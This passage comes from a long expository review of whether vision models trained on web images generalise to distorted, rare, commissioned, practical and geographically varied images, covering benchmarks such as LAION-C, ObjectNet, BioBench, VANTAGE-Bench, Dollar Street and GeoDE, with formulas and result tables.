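Some of that information may not come from the object, however. At the highest strength, the stickers hide about 92% of it, and the researchers suspect that models recognise some pictures from scraps of background. Covered pictures may also be less strange to some models than they look, because one common training method hides parts of each image and has the model fill them in. The models and people made different mistakes, too. The researchers measured their agreement with

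κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of pictures on which the model and the person were both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance from their accuracy. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. It stayed below about 0.45, so a model's score can match a person's even though it fails on different pictures.

Training on similar images still made a large difference. When the researchers trained one model further on ImageNet photographs with the same distortions, its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. The distorted pictures therefore contained enough information for the higher scores, but the model needed the extra training to use it.

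For the critics, the main limitation is that every LAION-C picture began as an ImageNet photograph. Let g be the distortion. In the critics' notation, where s(x) is the chance that view x reaches the test and e is the model's error, the test measures

error on distorted web images = E_q[s(x) × e(g(x))] ÷ E_q[s(x)].

The distortion changes what the model receives but not s(x). A stove that nobody photographed is still missing, and photogenic views are still overrepresented. The shapes and stickers are also added after the photographer has chosen the angle, light and distance. In a real kitchen, all of these can be unusual at once, and the object may also be unfamiliar. Good results on LAION-C make it more plausible that models could handle such a scene, but LAION-C doesn't test this directly.

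### How often a concept appears

A training set can prepare a model for a test through close matches, styles, or the number of examples of each thing. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) collected 4,029 concepts, including object categories, actions and the nouns in captions, from 27 test sets and counted how often each appeared in five web collections.

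To count concepts in captions, the researchers reduced each word to its dictionary form and built an index from words to captions. For a concept of several words, they kept the captions that contained all of them. For the pictures, they used RAM++, a model that tags an image with every concept it detects from a given list. They then counted only the pairs in which both the caption and the picture matched the concept. Requiring both matters because captions often don't match their pictures. In the Flickr images from YFCC, 36% of pairs had no concept in common, compared with 5% in LAION's 400 million pairs.

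Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of matching pairs).

The values of a and b depend on the model and the test, but the pattern appeared across collections, networks and tasks. Under this pattern, each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the number of examples rather than adding a fixed number.

If a were 20 points and b were 10 (invented figures), a rare kind of stove with 100 pictures in a collection of 400 million would score 40%, and an ordinary kitchen object with 100,000 pictures would score 70%. The stove would need 1,000 pictures to reach 50% and 100,000 to reach 70%. If the only way to find more is to enlarge the whole crawl in the same proportions, reaching 70% would take a crawl a thousand times larger, or 400 billion pairs. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* estimates that the Internet can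 supply about that many images, videos and texts. A crawl ten times the original size would raise both scores by 10 points, leaving the 30-point difference between them unchanged.

Someone who collects pictures of the rare stove on purpose needs far less data. The 99,900 extra pictures would add only 0.025% to the original collection. Exponentially more data is needed when those pictures have to come from a general crawl.

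The formula can't hold indefinitely as the number of pictures grows, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. It is also undefined for an object with no pictures, because zero has no logarithm. It describes averages over groups of concepts, so accuracy on a particular rare object may be much higher or lower than the average for its group.

A correlation also doesn't prove that rarity causes the errors. Rare things may simply be harder to tell apart, as many bird species are. To test whether near copies explained the correlation, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million LAION images most similar to the tests, using the method from the first similarity study, and retrained CLIP. Accuracy fell substantially, but the straight-line relationship between frequency and accuracy remained, so it was not just due to near copies. The same relationship appeared in models trained on 30 million generated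 image-text pairs, whose common and rare concepts differed from the web's. This makes it less likely that the things that are rare on the web just happen to be difficult.

More than two-thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the collections, and mostly the same ones were rare in every collection. Concept frequencies in LAION correlated with those in each of three other collections at between 0.63 and 0.76. Merging collections would therefore do little to improve coverage of the rare concepts, much as Basu and colleagues found for underrepresented countries.

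To test rare concepts directly, the researchers chose 290 of the least frequent ones, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. They downloaded 130,000 pictures of them from the web and checked the labels by hand. All 40 CLIP models scored lower on this set, called Let It Wag!, than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. But among the larger models, each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.58 points on Let It Wag!. A large model that gained 10 points on ImageNet would gain about 16 on the rare concepts, narrowing the gap by 6. This fits the finding by Wen and colleagues that CLIP depends less on how common a category is as its training data grows, and it suggests that assuming a fixed gap, as in the invented example, is too pessimistic.

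### New things and unusual scenes

These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. *What Remains OOD?*, the October 2026 paper that introduced OODConceptBench, tested 37 CLIP-type models released between 2021 and 2025. The benchmark has 560 concepts in seven groups, including things whose appearance has changed over time, cultural blind spots and unusual viewpoints.

Its makers collected pictures from web search and image generators, then used one of OpenAI's original CLIP models to discard those that looked too much like ImageNet's categories or a set of rarer categories. This left 30,752 images, slightly more than half of them generated. A harder subset contains the 14,285 images that the same CLIP model matched poorly to their intended concept.

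In this test, a model recognises a benchmark picture if the match between the picture and its concept is above a threshold, rather than by choosing from a list. The researchers set each model's threshold so that only about 5% of 2,000 unrelated pictures matched any of the benchmark's concepts strongly enough to exceed it. The test is closer to open-set recognition than ordinary zero-shot classification is, because a picture can fail to match anything.

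The best model, EVA02-L/14 from 2023, recognised 79.8% of the full set and 59.6% of the harder one. Later models were not always better. On the full set, the average was 61.6% for models from 2021, 73.6% for 2022, 62.9% for 2023, 74.6% for 2024 and 72.5% for 2025. On the harder set, the average rose from 22.8% in 2021 to 52.4% in 2025, but this overstates the improvement, because all five models from 2021 were OpenAI's CLIP models and one of them was used to select the harder pictures, based on which ones it had difficulty with.

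Changes within the groups are more informative. Between the 2021 and 2025 models, recognition of things affected by the passage of time rose from 30.4% to 54.2% on the full set, as one would expect if newer crawls contained newer pictures. Recognition of the cultural blind spots fell from 77.8% to 66.2%. But the models also differ in size, training method and data, so these results can't show that the year of release caused either change.

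The low scores on the harder set may partly come from wrong labels. The manual check removed damaged files but did not confirm that each picture showed the concept in its label. Web searches return some irrelevant pictures, and these would tend to end up in the harder set because it was made by choosing pictures that match their concept poorly. The benchmark counts it as a failure when a model correctly rejects such a picture.

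### Common and rare names

*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbot-style models on 3,500 pictures of specific things, from famous landmarks and logos to obscure species and crafts. Answers must be exact, so "dog" is wrong for a Bichon Frise. The team works at Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. To make memorised pictures less useful, they discarded any image whose similarity to one in LAION or Common Crawl exceeded 0.95 and replaced the discarded images with video screenshots.

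Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 47.4%, Kimi K2.5 46.3%, Claude Opus 4.5 36.8% and GPT-5.2 28.0%. These scores are from January 2026, and the companies have released stronger models since. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, a November 2026 paper, still uses 1,874 of the benchmark's English questions to test how well models recognise specific things.

The scores are low partly because Zhou and colleagues removed many easy questions. They tried the questions on five leading models, dropped those that all five answered correctly and kept only some of the other easy ones. For 28% of the questions in the final set, none of the five models had answered correctly. A score of 47% therefore doesn't mean that a model fails to name half of the things it is likely to encounter.

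The comparison between common and rare things is more useful. According to The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent*, the team checked how common the things were against a large reference vocabulary and found that the models did worse on rarer ones. Gemini 3 Pro did best on sport (59.4%) and brands (52.4%), which the team thinks are especially well covered online, and scored 45.1% on nature. So the link between frequency and accuracy that Udandarao and colleagues found in CLIP also appears in much more capable models. The models are also overconfident. The Decoder reports that Gemini 3 Pro gave a confidence of at least 95% for more than 85% of its answers, although fewer than half were right.

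Removing near copies of training images from the test makes it unlikely that the models scored well by memorizing the pictures, but they still had to memorize the names. A model can't work out what a particular temple is called from its shape and materials if the name never appeared in its training data.

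## Whether progress on web photographs carries over to images made for other purposes

Many images, such as a photograph of a patient's retina, a frame from a traffic camera or a picture that a researcher commissioned, exist because someone needed them or paid for them. These images skip most of the steps by which a view reaches a web collection, so they are a good test of whether progress on web photographs carries over. But a model can score low on them because they show views that are rare online, because the labels are wrong or ambiguous, or because the task needs specialist knowledge, such as the name of an obscure temple. Only low scores caused by rare views directly support the critics' claim that web-trained models cannot handle what the web leaves out.

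### Household objects photographed to order

The best-known commissioned test is ObjectNet, which Barbu, Mayo and colleagues released in 2019. It has 50,000 pictures in 313 categories. Mechanical Turk workers took them at home with a phone app that assigned the object, background, rotation and viewpoint. A worker might have to lay a chair on its side and photograph it from above.

Photographers were assigned views instead of choosing them, but the choice of objects was still limited. Borji (2021) points out in *Contemplating real-world object classification* that the objects had to be indoor things that many people own and can move, and could not be very large, very small, fragile or dangerous.

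The makers also tried to keep the test out of training sets. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), the licence forbids tuning a model's parameters on ObjectNet, and anyone who posts one of its pictures online must keep the one-pixel-wide red border around it.

ObjectNet shares 113 categories with ImageNet, so researchers could test ImageNet classifiers on those categories without further training. The best models of the time scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. *ObjectNet Dataset* (Borji, 2020) reports that people in a pilot study named about 95% of the objects, although their task was slightly different because they were listing everything in the scene.

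### The dispute over scoring

Borji argued that comparing models' accuracy on ImageNet and ObjectNet was unfair. An ImageNet photograph usually shows one object close up, while an ObjectNet picture often shows several objects in a cluttered room and has a label for only one. If that label is "teapot", a model that names the table under the teapot is marked wrong.

To correct for this, Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 pictures of the shared categories, and gave six older networks only what was inside the box. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than in the makers' published results. When Borji ran both the full and boxed pictures through his own code, the boxes added 20 to 30 points, but his scores on the full pictures were lower than the makers'. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. Borji estimated that even if the makers' best scores rose by 30 points, a gap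 of at least 15 points would remain.

Cropping to the box improves accuracy for two reasons. It removes other objects that the model could correctly name, which fixes a labelling problem. It also centres and enlarges the object, much as a web photographer would have done, so part of the recovered accuracy does depend on the source of the images. A person has to draw the box, so a robot working in a kitchen would not have one.

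Problems with the labels also account for some of the remaining gap. While drawing the boxes, Borji found wrong labels, objects mostly hidden by the hand holding them, and categories that are easy to confuse, such as bath towels and hand towels. People also tended to struggle with the pictures that were hard for the models.

### How later models closed most of the gap

Goyal and colleagues' largest Instagram model, from 2022, still scored about 26 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Newer models do much better. The table shows accuracy in percent from two 2025 papers. *DINOv3* fitted a simple classifier to each model's features using ImageNet's labelled photographs, while *Perception Encoder*, by Bolya, Huang and colleagues, reports zero-shot results.

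| Model | Method | ImageNet | ObjectNet, 113 shared categories | ObjectNet, all 313 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Classifier fitted to ImageNet | 87.3 | 66.4 | – |
| ViT-22B | Classifier fitted to ImageNet | 89.5 | 74.3 | – |
| DINOv3 | Classifier fitted to ImageNet | 88.4 | 79.0 | – |
| Perception Encoder | Classifier fitted to ImageNet | 89.3 | 80.2 | – |
| InternVL-C | Zero-shot | 83.2 | 80.6 | 67.2 |
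| SigLIP 2 | Zero-shot | 85.0 | 88.0 | 78.1 |
| Perception Encoder | Zero-shot | 85.4 | 88.2 | 79.0 |

The best models of 2025 lose about 9 points on ObjectNet when they use a classifier fitted to ImageNet, but they lose nothing in the zero-shot test. A zero-shot test usually offers only the names of the categories being tested, and choosing among 113 names is easier than choosing among 1,000, so the zero-shot result doesn't mean that ObjectNet has become easier than ImageNet.

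Perception Encoder, a vision-language model from Meta, appears in both halves of the table. With a classifier fitted to ImageNet, it scored 3.9 points higher on ImageNet than with zero-shot classification, but 8 points lower on ObjectNet. The number of class names it had to choose from may explain part of the loss. But fitting a classifier to ImageNet had also raised CLIP's ImageNet score without improving its results on other tests.

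The ImageNet scores are themselves partly a result of bad labels. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used a complete relabelling of ImageNet's validation photographs, in which 11.1% of the original labels turned out to be wrong. A classifier that always named something really in the picture would therefore score at most about 89%. ViT-22B and Perception Encoder scored slightly more than that, so they must have reproduced some of ImageNet's mistakes. Some of the last few points on ImageNet are of no use in anyone's kitchen. (The exact ceiling is uncertain, since another relabelling put the share of wrong labels at 15.7%.)

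Guo also notes that tests made of pictures that earlier models got wrong can collect bad labels, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the label is wrong. Of the ImageNet photographs that all 66 of Guo's ordinary classifiers got wrong, 61% were mislabelled. ObjectNet avoids this problem because its makers made the pictures difficult by assigning the views, rather than by selecting pictures that models had failed on.

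ObjectNet scores usually cover only the categories shared with ImageNet, which Bolya and colleagues consider a bias towards ImageNet. On all 313 categories, Perception Encoder's accuracy drops from 88.2% to 79.0%. A longer list of names can't raise the model's accuracy on the shared categories, so if 79.0% is an average over all 50,000 images, the model gets at least 74% of the images in the other 200 categories right. All the images have the same source, so the drop must be due to the longer list, confusable categories or objects the model has learned less well.

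Better training methods also helped to close the gap. Bolya and colleagues kept the same web images but gained 2.4 points on ObjectNet by randomly cropping and flipping them and changing their brightness and colour. Cropping gives the model partial and off-centre views, and darkening a bright photograph imitates a dim room. Developers can therefore create some of the views missing from the web by altering the photographs they have. The team judged its changes partly by an average of six tests that included ObjectNet, so the final score is not entirely independent evidence.

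More than a year later, *IronViT* (2026) compared models on ImageNet and four of its variants, but not on ObjectNet. Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 were still the strongest.

ObjectNet was once some of the critics' best evidence, but it now supports the defenders' case. Its pictures show views that few people would choose to post, yet models trained on billions of web images recognise most of the objects.

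### Images collected for practical tasks

Commissioned pictures of chairs and teapots still show things that are common online. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) instead studied images that people had collected to solve practical problems. Earlier research had found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on 12 other standard datasets, but Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt found that all 12 had been taken from the web, often through keyword searches on Flickr or Google.

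They chose six datasets from other sources and measured how far each was from ImageNet with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the feature vectors that a trained network produces for two sets of images. If the vectors have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, then

distance = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

It is zero when the means and covariances match. The practical datasets were farther from ImageNet than the web-scraped ones.

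The researchers then further trained 19 networks, with ImageNet scores from 57% to 83%, on every task and compared the results. The table covers the networks that scored above 70% on ImageNet. The last column shows the average gain on the task, in points out of 100, for each extra point on ImageNet.

| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain per ImageNet point |
|---|---|---|
| Naming animals in camera-trap pictures | 0.17 | 0.11 |
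| Grading eye disease in retinal photographs | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Identifying proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Detecting melanoma in pictures of skin | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Diagnosing disease in cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Classifying land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

A network that scored 10 points higher on ImageNet would score about 3 points higher on the protein images and 0.2 points higher on the cassava leaf images.

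A flat result can also mean that a task has no room for improvement. This explains the satellite images, where nearly every network scored above 98.5%. But the retinal photographs did have room for improvement, because larger images, extra data and more varied alterations of the training pictures raised an old network's score by at least 0.03, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the clinicians. The small number of categories doesn't explain the flat results either, because when Fang and colleagues ran the same experiment on CIFAR-10, a web-scraped set with only ten categories, networks that were better on ImageNet were clearly better there too.

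The source of the images explains the results on the six tasks poorly. The microscope task benefited most from progress on ImageNet, although its images look nothing like ImageNet's. The cassava task hardly benefited, even though its pictures are ordinary photographs from a cheap camera. Telling four leaf diseases apart, grading a retina and recognising a melanoma all require specialist knowledge, and ImageNet has very few plant categories and none comparable to the medical categories in these tasks.

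The camera traps are the clearest case of an unusual image source. Animals appear at difficult angles, and some labels are misleading because every frame in a burst gets the same label, even after the animal has left. Better ImageNet networks helped somewhat on this task, but broader web data helped more. Fang and colleagues trained a CLIP model further on the task, and it reached 83.4%, higher than any of the 19 ImageNet networks. CLIP's most capable design also beat them on four of the six tasks without using larger images. Among networks of the same design, CLIP's web data helped on animals, proteins and cassava leaves.

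All the networks received training images from the task itself, so the experiment tests whether designs that win on ImageNet are better designs elsewhere. It can't show how a web-trained model would do on unfamiliar views without that extra training. This makes it better evidence against relying on web tests than against training on web images. The researchers do suspect that even training on the entire web would not guarantee good results on other images. They suggest that a large enough model with enough web data can still do well on almost any web-scraped test, because the test comes from the same distribution as the training data.

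### Ecology

*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) made a similar comparison with newer models. It combines nine ecology tasks and 3.1 million images, including camera-trap pictures, drone video, microscope images of plankton and pressed plants from herbariums. Stevens kept each of 46 models fixed and fitted a simple classifier to its features for every task. Most tasks use macro-F1, which combines precision (the share of pictures the model labels as a species that really show it) with recall (the share of pictures of a species that the model finds). It gives every species equal weight, however rare.

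ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variance in the models' average BioBench scores, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% to 58%. Among models that scored above 75% on ImageNet, Stevens reports that the ranking was wrong 30% of the time. This figure comes from a formula and not from counting pairs of models:

chance that the model with the higher ImageNet score is worse on BioBench = ½ × (1 − ρ),

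where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, equal to 1 if both tests rank the models identically. Stevens gives ρ as 0.42 for these models, which yields 29%. Its confidence interval, from 0.15 to 0.65, would allow anything from about 18% to 43%, where coin-flipping gives 50%. Another passage in the paper gives ρ as 0.55, which would make the share about 23%. The formula is also only approximate, since it is exact for a different rank correlation (Kendall's) that is usually smaller. And a correlation tends to weaken whenever one keeps only a narrow range of scores, so some of the drop above 75% would occur with any pair of tests.

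Individual models show more clearly what causes the disagreement.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Fungi | Pressed plants | Camera traps | Drone video | Average of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 88.9 | 39.0 | 65.2 | 29.3 | 58.4 | 43.5 |
| DINOv2 | 86.7 | 34.2 | 64.3 | 30.5 | 53.7 | 41.7 |
| AIMv2 | 86.7 | 34.4 | 48.3 | 20.5 | 58.9 | 36.9 |
| BioCLIP 2 | 80.0 | 51.0 | 73.1 | 24.7 | 48.0 | 41.7 |

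BioCLIP 2 was trained on pictures of organisms matched with their species names. It scores much lower than SigLIP 2 on ImageNet but is far better at naming fungi and pressed plants, which requires specialist knowledge. It loses this advantage on camera-trap images and drone video, where the pictures themselves are unusual. Including such a model in the comparison lowers the correlation with ImageNet, but that drop is not evidence about web photographs.

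DINOv2 and AIMv2 are a better example for the critics. They have the same ImageNet score, and neither specialises in biology, but DINOv2 scores 10 points higher on camera-trap images. Their ImageNet scores would not help someone choose between them for that job.

BioBench is also not entirely separate from the web. By Stevens's classification, one of its nine tasks uses web video and three use citizen science, in which volunteers submit photographs, so someone still chose to take and share each picture. Since CLIP appeared in 2021, the only models to set new records on the benchmark have been CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, all of which learned from web images and their text. Web training has therefore continued to improve results on BioBench, even though ImageNet scores have become a poor predictor of them.

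### Objects that are hard to find by name

All these tests only require a model to name what an image shows, while detection also requires it to mark where each object is. Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025) built *Roboflow100-VL* from 100 detection datasets that they considered rare in web training, with 164,149 images including X-rays, aerial pictures and factory parts. Some of the researchers work for Roboflow, a company that hosts image datasets and sells computer vision tools. The score is mean average precision, which is high if the model ranks its correct boxes above its mistakes. A box counts as correct only if it has the right name and overlaps enough with the box a person drew.

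| Model | Examples of each category | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | None, names only | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None, names only | 13.3 |
| GroundingDINO | None, names only | 15.7 |
| GroundingDINO | 10 | 33.3 |
| YOLOv11, medium size | Full training set | 56.5 |

GroundingDINO is a specialised open-vocabulary detector, and YOLOv11 is a small network that detects only what its training set covers. On an older collection from the same website, GroundingDINO scored 49.2 without examples.

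The low zero-shot scores are weaker evidence for the critics than they seem, because the team deliberately favoured datasets with hard category names. Some are ambiguous, such as "button", which could be on a shirt or a machine, and others are acronyms, such as "DIP" and "MCP", which refer to finger joints. In volleyball pictures, the model has to find a "block" and a "set", which even a person who had looked at sports photographs all their life could fail to do if they didn't know the rules.

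The scores by subject also suggest that object names matter more than viewpoint. GroundingDINO scored 21.8 on aerial images, which have an unusual viewpoint, but only 13.0 on sports and 7.9 on documents, though both are common online. It scored lowest on medical images, at 2.1, where both the type of picture and the vocabulary are specialised.

Written instructions raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 5.4 to 7.4 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 13.3 to 6.1. If names were the whole problem, instructions should have helped both. Robicheaux and colleagues suspect that these models learned detection from rigidly worded prompts and can't make good use of longer ones. Ten examples per category worked much better for GroundingDINO, but examples show both what a name means and what the pictures look like, so the improvement could come from either or both.

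A few examples can help a lot. In a 2025 competition on 20 of the datasets, the winning team scored 50.1 with ten examples per category, while the organisers' best attempt scored 33.3. All these results are for models from 2025 or earlier, and Google and others have since released much stronger ones.

The fully trained detectors give cleaner evidence on whether progress on web photographs carries over, because training on the datasets removes the problem of unclear names. YOLOv11 beats its predecessor YOLOv8 by 1 to 2 points on COCO, a standard detection test made of everyday web photographs, but on Roboflow100-VL the two are within half a point at all three sizes tested. This is a small difference on one family of networks, but it agrees with what Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt found for ImageNet.

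### Cameras above roads and warehouses

*VANTAGE-Bench* (Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 vision-language models, including the most recent ones, on material such as footage from cameras mounted 8 to 20 feet above roads and warehouse floors. The researchers work at Clemson University and at NVIDIA, which has an interest in the result because it made six of the models. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash (69.5) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (68.0) nevertheless had the highest overall scores, ahead of NVIDIA's best model (63.6).

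Bhat and colleagues measured the effect of the footage by comparing models' scores on VANTAGE-Bench with those their developers had published for similar tasks on consumer video and photographs. Google and OpenAI no longer publish such scores, so the comparison depends mostly on the open Qwen3-VL models. The table shows the change in score for the largest Qwen3-VL model, followed by scores on VANTAGE-Bench.

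| Task | Main source of images | Qwen3-VL 32B, change from consumer test | Qwen3-VL 32B | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about a video | Fixed cameras | −5.3 | 71.3 | 78.1 | 76.8 |
| Check whether an event happened | Fixed cameras | −22.1 | 60.0 | 76.1 | 82.0 |
| Say when an event starts and ends | Fixed cameras | −14.4 | 46.8 | 55.7 | 51.5 |
| Find the object that a phrase describes | Drones | −19.5 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 75.8 |
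| Pick out an object by its position | Vehicles | +8.3 | 75.6 | 81.9 | 79.2 |

Three of the five tasks became much harder, answering questions became slightly harder, and picking out objects became easier, which suggests that the unusual views are not a general obstacle. The drop in finding objects can't come from fixed cameras, because the pictures for that task were taken by drones. The drop in checking events is the least reliable figure, because the two tests use different scoring formulas.

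The timing task allows the fairest comparison because the prompt and scoring were the same on both kinds of video. The score is the overlap between the model's interval and the true one, divided by the total time the two cover. If an event lasts from second 10 to second 20 and the model answers 15 to 25, the score is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. Qwen3-VL 32B averaged 61.2% on the consumer videos and 46.8% on VANTAGE-Bench. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the 17 models, scored only 55.7% on VANTAGE-Bench.

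This is direct evidence that footage recorded for another purpose can be harder, although about a fifth of the timing videos are computer simulations of things like collisions. The main reason may be how much of the clip the event fills, rather than the camera angle. In the consumer videos, people act out a scripted activity that takes up much of the clip, while a warehouse camera may record a long uneventful period before a brief accident. Camera angle and event length both vary with the source of the video, but a model could handle overhead views well and still misjudge when an event happens.

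A comparison of three models supports this explanation. All three were built on the same base, but each had more training on physical environments than the last. The model with the most of this training scored 26.1 points higher than the one with the least at tracking a moving object and 14.2 points higher at locating objects, but only 3.7 points higher at timing events. Two of the models are NVIDIA's, and the tracking videos come from a synthetic NVIDIA collection, so those two may have trained on similar scenes. Bhat and colleagues suspect that timing improved so little because videos with precisely timed labels are scarce, while datasets with boxes around objects are plentiful.

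## Whether larger and wider crawls close the gap between regions

If a web crawl has too few pictures of Kenyan kitchens, a larger crawl might fix the problem. If so, models trained on larger crawls, or on captions in more languages, should perform more equally across the world's regions than older models did. Regions are convenient for testing this because researchers can compare photos of the same kind of object taken in different places.

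### Photographs of ordinary homes

In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) ran publicly available object-recognition systems on photographs of household items from many countries. The systems did relatively poorly on items from countries with low household incomes. Some objects, such as dish soap, look different from place to place, and others appear in unfamiliar surroundings, such as a toothbrush outside a bathroom. More pictures of unfamiliar dish soaps should help systems recognize them. The toothbrush poses a different problem, because a system may have learned what a toothbrush looks like and still depend on the bathroom around it.

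The photographs came from Dollar Street, a collection by professional and volunteer photographers who visited people's homes and recorded each household's income. The current research version covers 63 countries and has 38,479 pictures, more than twice as many as the version Goyal and colleagues used to test their Instagram models.

Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) commissioned a larger set, *GeoDE*, through Appen, a company that pays people around the world for small data tasks. It has 61,940 pictures of 40 kinds of object, spread roughly evenly over Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Europe, Southeast Asia and West Asia. More than 4,500 workers were each given the name of an object and photographed up to three different examples of it in Appen's app, with their phone's location turned on. Appen's staff then checked every picture by hand. Three or four countries supplied most of the pictures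 for each region. The African pictures, for example, come mainly from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. The set cost $1.08 a picture, or about $67,000 in total, not counting the researchers' time.

Few people would post pictures of dustbins and light switches, so GeoDE paid for them. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that GeoDE's stoves look more used than ImageNet's, which brings the set closer to the greasy stove in the critic's example. But the instructions also asked for a single object in good light, with nothing in front of it, filling at least a quarter of the frame. GeoDE's images therefore come from varied places but still largely show objects clearly, as web images tend to.

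On these pictures, one of OpenAI's original CLIP models scored 85.8% for Europe and 78.7% for Africa. The gaps between regions were far larger for some individual objects. CLIP recognised 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia, and over 88% of fences in Europe but 60% in Africa. To check whether these gaps were due to chance, Ramaswamy and colleagues randomly divided each object's pictures into six groups, 500 times. For 31 of the 40 objects, at least one region's accuracy fell outside the range that random division would produce 95% of the time. This remained true for 21 objects under a stricter threshold that allows for testing 40 objects at once.

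Some of this may come from the word "stove" rather than the pictures. Workers submitted too few pictures of stoves until the instructions defined a stove as any cooking surface, whether electric, gas or induction. If people weren't sure that a portable induction plate counts as a "stove", CLIP is unlikely to have learned that it does from the captions people write.

### How a gap can widen while every region improves

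Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?*, tested 98 models on both sets, from small ImageNet classifiers to CLIP models trained on two billion image-text pairs. For each test, they calculated how much accuracy rose per point gained on ImageNet, the same slope that Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt used for practical tasks. The slope averaged 1.44 across ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, but was 0.53 on Dollar Street. By these figures, accuracy improved 2.7 times as fast on the standard tests, though the paper's headline figure is 2.5. Even on ObjectNet, which shows objects at odd angles, the slope was 1.46, so better models improved much faster there than on Dollar Street's photos of unfamiliar homes.

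Richards and colleagues then measured the gap between regions. If P_i is a model's accuracy in region i,

geographic disparity = the largest value of |P_i − P_j| over all pairs of regions.

The gap between regions was in practice Europe's accuracy minus Africa's. On Dollar Street, it grew from 5.4 points for the weakest models to 19.1 for the strongest, although accuracy rose in both regions.

A small invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a weak model names 30% of the objects in European homes and 25% of those in African homes, and each extra point on ImageNet adds 0.8 points in Europe and 0.4 in Africa. A model 30 points better on ImageNet will then score 54% in Europe and 37% in Africa. Both regions have improved, but the gap has grown from 5 points to 17. More generally, if accuracy in a region is a + b × (ImageNet accuracy), then

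gap = (a_Europe − a_Africa) + (b_Europe − b_Africa) × (ImageNet accuracy),

which grows for as long as b is larger for Europe. Richards and colleagues found that it was almost twice as large.

The tripling sounds worse than it is, because a model that recognises very little anywhere can't have a large gap. ResNets, a family of ImageNet networks that dates from 2015, already had an average gap of 14.5 points on Dollar Street, and the best CLIP model had one of 17.0. Most of the growth therefore came at the weak end of the range. Moving from ImageNet to billions of web pictures added only a little to the gap, though it certainly didn't close it. (Goyal and colleagues had seen a slight narrowing between rich and poor homes, but they gave credit for any of a model's top five answers.)

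Dollar Street's labels probably add to the gap. To test ImageNet classifiers on it, researchers match each Dollar Street topic to an ImageNet category, and some of the matches only fit a well-equipped home. "Washing clothes" becomes "washing machine", "doing dishes" becomes "dishwasher" and "medication" becomes "medicine cabinet". If a family washes its clothes in a bucket, a model that correctly labels the image "bucket" is marked wrong, and this will happen mostly with images from poorer homes. These mismatches can't explain the whole gap, because Richards and colleagues still found one when they let the CLIP models choose among Dollar Street's own labels.

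On GeoDE, the gap showed no trend. It averaged 5.0 points for the ResNets and was 6.5 for the best CLIP model. The results may differ from Dollar Street's because of who took part. Dollar Street's photographers deliberately visited households with a range of incomes, while GeoDE's workers all had a smartphone and a connection good enough for paid online work. Income clearly affects the gap. When Richards and colleagues compared European and African homes in the same income band, one CLIP model's gap was 6.6 points in one band and 8.7 in another, about half the usual gap on Dollar Street as a whole.

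The choice of groups can determine how large a bias appears. In *GEOBS*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe geographic bias as a systematic difference in a model's performance across regions, beyond reasonable random fluctuation, and warn that the result depends on how one divides the map. Suppose that on each of two continents, half the pictures come from cities and half from villages, and a model scores 90% on the city pictures and 70% on the village ones. The gap between the continents is zero, but the gap between cities and villages is 20 points. *GEOBS* therefore divides the same map in several ways (squares of different sizes, rings by distance, sectors by direction) and measures how far the results in each patch differ from those in the whole area. None of these divisions would separate poor households from rich ones a street away.

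### Captions in every language

Researchers have mostly used LAION and DataComp to train models on English text, and English captions come disproportionately from a few rich countries. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested what models lose when trained only on pairs with English captions. They trained SigLIP models on three versions of a Google web collection: the pairs with English captions, the pairs in all languages, and the pairs in all languages with captions machine-translated into English. Every model processed 10 billion pairs. The table shows accuracy in percent, except for the income gap, which is in points.

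| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| GeoDE | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Income gap on Dollar Street | 32.5 | – | 27.4 |
| Naming the country of a GeoDE picture | 23.2 | 37.1 | 36.5 |

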